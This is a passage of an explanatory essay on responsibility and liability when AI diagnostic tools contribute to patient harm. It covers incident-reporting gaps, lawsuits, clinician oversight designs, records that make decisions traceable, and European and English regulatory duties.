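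If the scheme paid without proof of fault, it could compensate the family in the altered case quickly. Berz suggests considering no-fault compensation in limited areas where opacity makes it impractical to work out who was responsible. But the scheme would only pay for the harm, and it may make it harder to learn who was to blame, because a family that has been paid has less reason to demand the hospital's records. The scheme could reduce this problem by investigating its larger claims and charging careless hospitals more.

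Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has obtained malpractice insurance, according to Tanner. Anderson thinks this may be a sign that more technology companies will accept some liability, especially for tools that act with less supervision. He also said Utah was considering shared liability.

Malpractice insurance could compensate a patient if, for example, an AI system renews a drug that has become dangerous because the patient's kidneys are failing. But it ordinarily pays only when the policyholder is legally liable. If the law required proof of negligence and no one could reasonably have prevented the system's mistake, the insurer might owe the patient nothing.

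A court would also have to decide what counts as negligence when software does part of a doctor's job. Lawton and colleagues ask whether the software should meet the standard of a reasonable doctor or of a reasonable AI system. A company that argued for a lower standard than a doctor's would be admitting that its software was worse than a doctor, and few customers would welcome that. The higher standard would make it easier for patients to recover damages, but it wouldn't make anyone at Doctronic blameworthy for an error they had no reasonable way to foresee.

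## Oversight designs and the records that make a decision traceable

A court or an insurer cannot decide whether anyone was negligent until somebody finds out what the software did and how people responded to it. A decision is traceable if someone can reconstruct afterwards who and what contributed to it, and how. When AI devices have gone wrong, this has often been impossible to do from the published reports.

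### What accident reports leave out

Manufacturers in the United States must tell the FDA if one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one next time. Hospitals have to report some events too. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found that many lacked basic facts:

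| Missing fact | AI devices | Medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be a mistake, because the paper's counts (509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information") come to 65%. That is still well above the figure for devices generally. Without a location, readers of a report can't find out which hospital's settings the device was using or whether it had failed there before.

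In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), 148 of 429 reports (34.5%) contained too little information to tell whether the AI had contributed to the event.

In a case from January 2019, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a system that analyses the heart, but later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the result was wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. The database lists this as an injury associated with an AI device, but HeartFlow's investigation concluded that the software had worked properly and an analyst had made the mistake. That may well be true, but it is also the explanation that least damages the product's reputation. Babic and colleagues want independent investigators to examine serious injuries before anyone files a report.

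Some problems never reach the database. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it, and few would think to report that as a malfunction. Reports about single patients also can't reveal inaccurate risk predictions, which show up only when someone compares many predictions with patients' outcomes. The original CT case would probably go unreported as well, because the software gave a correct warning.

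The number of reports is a poor guide to safety. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the events that Babic and colleagues studied. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported events for only 36 of 691 devices. The others may be safe, or their users may not have reported failures. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people use each device.

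Recalls provide some evidence about causes. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled by August 2024. Problems with how people used the device came up for 12 of the 43, and problems with the software for 11. An investigator who examined only the software would miss many of the problems with use.

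It can also be hard to establish which software was involved. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that most regulators' databases don't label devices as using AI, and that approvals, accidents and recalls are usually in separate databases. The same device may have different names in different countries. Even researchers who find a study of the right device may be unable to tell whether the study's results apply to the current version.

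ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026, as Taylor (2026) reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is investigating software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* warns that the routes for reporting AI incidents may not yet be mature enough to pick up new risks. The investigation will also cover how people understand accountability for this software, but HSSIB doesn't expect to publish its findings until summer 2027.

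### Two strokes after sinus surgery

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a dispute over the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that, and has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. Some of the increase could be due to surgeons using the system more often.

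Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations are suing. One, Erin Ralph, alleges that the system misled her surgeon in June 2022. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The other alleges that the same surgeon, a paid consultant for Acclarent, had warned the company about unresolved problems, and that the company accepted 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

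Reuters couldn't verify the allegations, partly because a court order protects the relevant records. If the allegations are true, the designers and the executives who released the software both contributed to the injuries, and what the surgeon knew would also matter. Otherwise, the patients may have suffered a known surgical complication while the system happened to be on. Comparing a recording of the instrument positions the system displayed with scans of the injured arteries would help show which explanation is right.

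Investigators can do much better when they have access to everyone involved. HSSIB examined delays in diagnosing a type of heart attack in ambulances, where crews use software that interprets the heart's electrical signals. The published summaries don't establish that this software uses AI. HSSIB found problems with the equipment's ability to recognise these heart attacks, the crews' ability to do so, and the clinical support available to them, according to the College of Paramedics' *Report identifies risks in ambulance ECG interpretation and timely STEMI diagnosis* (2025). HSSIB recommended that ambulance services check whether equipment suits their needs before buying it. It also recommended, in *12-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs) in ambulance services*, that crews be able to speak to hospital specialists and make the decision with them. In the CT case, investigators would similarly need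 to ask why the hospital chose the software and whether the radiologist could get help.

### Signing off the output

The simplest oversight design requires a clinician to check the software's output and sign it. The signature identifies one person who approved the decision, but it doesn't show how long they spent checking, or whether they checked at all.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews evidence of how often clinicians' checks fail. At 16 clinics in Kenya, reviewers judged that a language model had given actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Clinicians were free to reject them, but 67 of the 115 appeared in the final notes. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, the model made no significant difference to how often treatment failed, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to it. Harmful recommendations that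 clinicians approve may therefore not often injure anyone, but a clinician's approval is weak evidence that a recommendation was sound.

Explaining an AI's output may do little to protect clinicians from its errors. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians that Sebin and Karaman Sebin also discuss, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly reduce this effect. Their review cites an argument that oversight is meaningful only if the clinician has enough knowledge, time to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. A radiologist who has twenty seconds per scan lacks the time to think, even if they sign the report.

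### Forming an opinion first

A hospital can hide the software's output until the clinician has recorded an opinion. This stops the clinician from simply copying the output, and the hospital learns what they thought before and after seeing it. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of animals to test the effect of giving a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Radiologists who did so were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Giving the provisional answer didn't lengthen the task.

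This result is worrying for the original CT case, where the radiologist wrongly overruled a correct flag. Someone who has already written "no bleed" may defend that answer instead of reconsidering it. The design would work better with a rule that sends disagreements to a second radiologist who hasn't seen the first report. The design also depends on an honest first reading, because a busy radiologist could write "normal" on every scan and start looking only when a flag appears.

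### Reminders when the clinician disagrees

A reminder takes less time because it appears only when the clinician and the software disagree. The physicians in Liu and Wu's study did better with reminders, though perhaps because of the other help that came with them.

Responding to ten written cases is also very different from months of work. With the error rates from the earlier example, a radiologist would disagree with the software on about 140 of every 1,000 scans at the low-threshold hospital and about 75 at the high-threshold hospital. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept alerts less often as the alerts repeat. Radiologists who see a reminder on one scan in seven could soon start closing it without reading it.

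The hospital could limit reminders to the most dangerous disagreements, such as an overruled flag on a patient who may be about to get t-PA. But a reminder can't help in the altered case, because the software and the radiologist agree that there is no bleed. Researchers have also tried withholding some of the AI's recommendations from clinicians, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that this reduced automation bias.

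### Reviewing a consultation from a distance

Software can also talk to the patient and have a physician review its work later. A Google team tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Its system, g-AMIE, asked patients about their symptoms by text but didn't give them individual medical advice. It then drafted a summary, possible diagnoses and a treatment plan for a primary care physician, who could edit the draft and remained responsible for the decision.

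The team used actors in 60 scenarios to compare g-AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians, both under the same restrictions. g-AMIE gathered information and drafted plans better than either group, and the final decisions after review were also better. Reviewing its work took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in an earlier study. According to the paper, the experiment didn't reproduce normal practice and probably underestimated the clinicians, who don't usually have to question a patient without giving advice.

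This design leaves a good record, because the conversation is in writing and the physician's edits show where they disagreed with the draft. Its weakness is that the physician has to judge a conversation they weren't part of. If the software never asks whether a patient takes blood thinners, the omission may not be obvious from a fluent summary. Reading the full transcript would make it easier to spot, but would use up some of the time saved. It would be fair to blame a physician for approving a plan that contradicted the summary, but much less fair to blame them for missing a symptom that neither the software nor the patient mentioned.

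### Monitoring the tool and withdrawing it

All of these designs examine one patient at a time, so they can't show that a tool is getting worse. A hospital can find that out by counting errors, and it can agree in advance what would make it restrict or withdraw the tool. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that for each stage, from the data to the harm, the hospital should choose what to measure, who answers for it, what result is unacceptable and what happens then. For a bleed detector, this could mean that the head of radiology must return to the previous version if the share of missed bleeds rises above a set limit.

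They give good reasons to keep counting. A prediction model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally produced more false positives over time. Another study they cite found that 44.9% of the FDA-approved radiology AI devices it examined had received software updates.

Missed bleeds are rare, however, so counting them is slow. The low-threshold software misses 4% of bleeds. If an update doubled this to 8%, a hospital would need to check roughly 200 patients with bleeds to have about an 80% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 5% of scans contain a bleed, that means checking roughly 4,000 scans. Ten similar hospitals using the same version and threshold could pool their results after about 400 scans each. They would also have to follow up patients whose scans the software hadn't flagged, or they would never find some of the misses.

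A hospital can monitor a tool carefully and still fail to act on problems if the person who sees the figures can't switch the tool off. Even when that person can, the benefit to patients is uncertain. Sebin and Karaman Sebin call their proposals testable safeguards rather than a validated standard, because there is little evidence that this kind of governance reduces harm.

### Tracking and tracing

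A hospital could adopt several of these designs without anyone having real control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which mainly discusses weapons and self-driving cars:

- **Tracking:** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
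- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

"System" can include people and procedures as well as software. In the original CT case, the software responded to the bleed, but the hospital as a whole didn't. The hospital bought the tool to keep t-PA away from patients who were bleeding, and this patient got it despite a correct warning. If radiologists had learned to ignore flags because the threshold was low, the hospital's setting worked against that purpose. The tracking condition can therefore fail even when the software is right and a doctor makes the final decision.

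Whether the case meets the tracing condition depends on what people at the hospital and the developer understood. A manager would meet it if they knew that two in three flags were false and that people could hold them responsible for the consequences. If the manager thought this was the developer's concern and the developer thought it was the hospital's, perhaps nobody would meet it.

In the altered case, the software doesn't respond to the bleed, so tracking fails for this patient. Tracing may still succeed, because the developer understands that its tool will miss some bleeds and that people may expect answers when it does. The family could then question the developer, though they couldn't blame it for the missed bleed.

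Every useful diagnostic tool makes mistakes, but the tracking condition doesn't specify how many are compatible with control. The tracing condition concerns only what a person could understand, so a hospital might satisfy it by training a junior radiologist thoroughly in the tool's weaknesses without giving them any influence over the threshold.

### Mapping who was responsible for what

Porter and colleagues propose a map in which each link has the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and specifies the sense of "responsible". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An AI system can cause an event or have a task, but it can't have a moral or legal duty, or bear blame or liability. They suggest starting with the causal links, because they treat causing an outcome as a condition for being blameworthy or liable for it.

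A simple map of the original CT case might contain these links:

| Actor | Occurrence | Sense of responsibility | What an investigator needs to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The flag | Cause and task | Whether the flag appeared, and to whom |
| Radiologist | The mistaken report | Cause and duty; perhaps blame | How they responded to the flag |
| Emergency physician | The dose of t-PA | Cause and duty | Whether they knew about the flag |
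| Hospital | The alert threshold | Duty; perhaps a cause of the mistaken report | Who chose it, and whether false alarms affected the radiologist |
| Developer | The information supplied with the tool | Duty | Whether the hospital received the error rates |

Like Thompson's advice to describe outcomes precisely, the map keeps investigators from concluding vaguely that "the hospital was responsible". Porter and colleagues also want to expose cases where one person carries too much responsibility or another evades it. An investigator using the map would notice if every question went to the radiologist.

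An investigator can't tell from a map how much each link matters. The map can also be wrong if the person drawing it leaves someone out. This one omits the data labellers and the regulator, and a lawyer for the developer might leave out the developer.

### Someone who answers for the structure

Thompson thinks that looking for the people who designed a faulty organisation often leads back to the problem of many hands. Many people may have shaped it over several years, and some will have left. The people who knew about a fault may not have been the ones who could correct it. He therefore proposes appointing overseers who must monitor the organisation and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, people will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the failure.

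Thompson wants new offices with precisely defined responsibilities, and doesn't think it's enough to add this duty to an existing manager's job. He accepts the irony that this adds more hands. The overseers must be independent, so that nobody can put undue pressure on them, and must know the organisation well. An overseer who meets both requirements will have trouble using compulsion or ignorance as an excuse.

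The hospital in the CT case could appoint an overseer for diagnostic software, with access to the error counts and the power to change the threshold, require second readings or turn the tool off. Suppose radiologists had been dismissing most flags for six months before the patient was injured. The overseer would be blameworthy for failing to notice and act, though not for the radiologist's report.

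Thompson points out that an overseer's independence and knowledge can conflict. Radiologists might admit only to a colleague they trust that they ignore flags, and that colleague may be reluctant to report them. An overseer paid by the hospital may also hesitate to turn off a tool that saves money. The worst arrangement would be to give an overseer the title without the powers, because the overseer would then take the blame for managers' decisions.

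In the altered case, the overseer may have done everything right, and the map may contain no link that deserves blame.

### What to record

None of this works after an accident unless people can find out what happened. ReachMD reports that ECRI wants clinicians to document when AI informs a diagnosis. A note that says "AI used" would be too little for the CT case, where the argument is about a particular flag and a setting. A useful record would contain at least the following:

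| What to record | Who or what records it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Software | Whether the hospital had tested this version |
| The input (the scan as the software received it) | Software | Whether the software had a complete, readable scan |
| The output and its stated uncertainty | Software | How strong the warning was |
| The alert threshold | Software | Whether another setting would have changed the alert |
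| Who saw which images, flags and reports, and when | Hospital's computer system | What each person could have known |
| The clinician's opinion before and after seeing the output | Clinician | Whether the software changed their mind |
| The reason for overruling the software | Clinician | Whether they had considered the warning |
| Who approved the settings, when and on what evidence | Hospital and developer | Who accepted the risk, and what they knew |

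The hospital fills in the last row once, rather than for each patient like the others, and updates it when the settings or the model change. This row is the easiest to neglect because the decision it records may be made in a meeting months before anyone is hurt.

### The CT case with and without the record

Without such a record, the investigator has the scan, the radiologist's report and the time the patient got t-PA. The hospital has updated the software since then, so rerunning the scan may produce a different result. The people involved may all be telling the truth as they remember it, but their accounts differ. The radiologist remembers looking carefully at the flagged area, while the emergency physician doesn't remember a flag. The manager believes the threshold was the developer's default, and the developer says the hospital chose it.

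Suppose instead that the hospital kept the full record, and it contains these entries:

- **January:** An imaging manager approves an alert threshold of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, after seeing the developer's error rates for version 4.1.
- **May:** The hospital installs version 4.2. The record contains no new test.
- **02:10 on the night:** Version 4.2 gives the scan a score of 0.71 and flags it.
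- **02:13:** The radiologist enters "no bleed" before seeing the flag.
- **02:14:** The flag appears. The radiologist looks at the marked image for 50 seconds, keeps the diagnosis and writes, "Calcium, unchanged since last scan."
- **02:17:** The emergency physician opens the report, which doesn't mention the flag.
- **02:22:** The patient gets t-PA.

The investigator can now check the radiologist's reason. If an earlier scan shows the same pale spot, the radiologist probably made an honest mistake about what it was. If there is no earlier scan, the reason was false, and the radiologist has much more to explain. The hospital's reports leave flags out, so the emergency physician has a good excuse for not knowing about this one, and the hospital has to explain the omission.

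Investigators can also use the score to test one of the explanations involving the threshold. If the high-threshold hospital uses 0.5, its software would have flagged this scan too, so the low threshold can have contributed only by making the radiologist trust flags less. One night's record can't prove that, but records from many nights could show whether radiologists at the two hospitals respond differently to flags with the same score.

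The way the software displayed its warning may also have been a problem. Suppose nine in ten flags with scores above 0.7 are correct, compared with one in three flags overall. The radiologist saw only the flag, not its score, and so couldn't tell a strong warning from a weak one. Whoever decided not to show the score would then have contributed to the harm, and without the record, their role might have been overlooked.

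In the altered case, the entries would show a score of perhaps 0.04, no flag, and a radiologist who examined the scan for a normal length of time. They would suggest that neither the radiologist nor the emergency physician did anything wrong. But the developer could run the same version on the same scan, look for the quirk and test for it in other images. If the developer found the quirk and left it in place, a later patient's injury would be foreseeable, and the developer could be blamed for it.

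### Time, box-ticking and blame

The software can make most of these entries automatically, but the clinician needs time to enter opinions and reasons. Suppose a first opinion takes ten seconds to enter and a reason for overruling a flag takes thirty. For every 1,000 scans, the first opinions would take almost three hours. Reasons for the 95 overruled flags at the low-threshold hospital would take about 48 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for the 22 at the high-threshold hospital. A hospital that doesn't have time for the first opinions could still require a reason for each overruled flag.

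Those reasons could soon become meaningless. If the form has a menu, a tired radiologist may choose "artefact" every time. If it requires a paragraph, the radiologist may accept a doubtful flag to finish the scan faster. The hospital could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons on a random sample of accepted flags, and by having a colleague compare some of the reasons with the images. It should also remove any question whose answers nobody uses.

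Records can also discourage justified disagreement. In the small X-ray experiment described earlier, radiologists followed wrong AI results somewhat more often when they believed the results would stay on file. Radiologists may fear that a lawyer will show a jury that the AI correctly flagged a bleed and that they rejected the flag after 50 seconds. Fifty seconds might have been enough for that image, but it could sound careless to jurors who already know there was a bleed.

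It is easier to turn a radiologist into a liability sink if the record covers some people in much more detail than others. Computers can easily time the radiologist's work to the second, but nobody times the manager who approved the threshold. An investigator with only the automatic entries would know a great deal about the person nearest the harm and almost nothing about anyone else.

Keeping fewer records wouldn't necessarily protect clinicians, because the report would still carry the radiologist's name, and a court may hold missing evidence against a hospital that had a duty to keep it. A better approach would be to record the hospital's and developer's decisions as carefully as the clinician's. A hospital could also promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes that they explain, though a court could still order it to hand over the record. The purpose Thompson considers most important,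 redesigning jobs to prevent failures, doesn't require punishing anyone.

### What European and English rules require

The EU's AI Act (2024) treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. A bleed detector would normally qualify. The Act divides the main duties between the developer and the hospital, which it calls the provider and the deployer:

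| | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Logs** | Build the system so that it records events automatically; keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| **Human oversight** | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, overrule it and stop it | Give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
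| **Monitoring** | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the developer and authorities if it may pose a risk |

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to begin on 2 August 2027, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed separately in the Act's third annex, which include triage of emergency patients.

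The logs that the Act requires could contain much less than the record in the CT case. They must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't require hospitals to record a clinician's first opinion or reason for overruling a flag. It has more specific rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, but not for disagreements about brain scans. The logs of those identification systems must identify the people who checked a match, and two people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

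Six months is also a short time to keep evidence. Joshua Sampson died in October 2015, and in May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court was still deciding which claims could continue. Other laws may require hospitals to keep medical records longer, but a log of software settings won't necessarily count as part of a patient's record.

The human oversight duties are more demanding. A hospital that assigns a radiologist to supervise software must also provide authority and support, so it would be hard to defend a rule that allows twenty seconds per scan and disciplines people who disagree with the software. The Act doesn't say how much time or authority is enough, and regulators or courts will probably have to decide.

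England's mandatory safety standards for digital health technology require both the manufacturer and the healthcare organisation to keep a hazard log and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a suitably trained clinician. This officer is close to Thompson's idea of a named overseer, but may be an employee with other duties and may lack the independence he wants.

A named officer is of limited use if no one checks that the officer is doing the job. HSSIB's investigation of electronic prescribing systems found no national oversight or enforcement of manufacturers' and healthcare providers' compliance with these standards. A hospital could therefore have an officer and a hazard log on paper, and no outsider might read the log until an injured patient took legal action.
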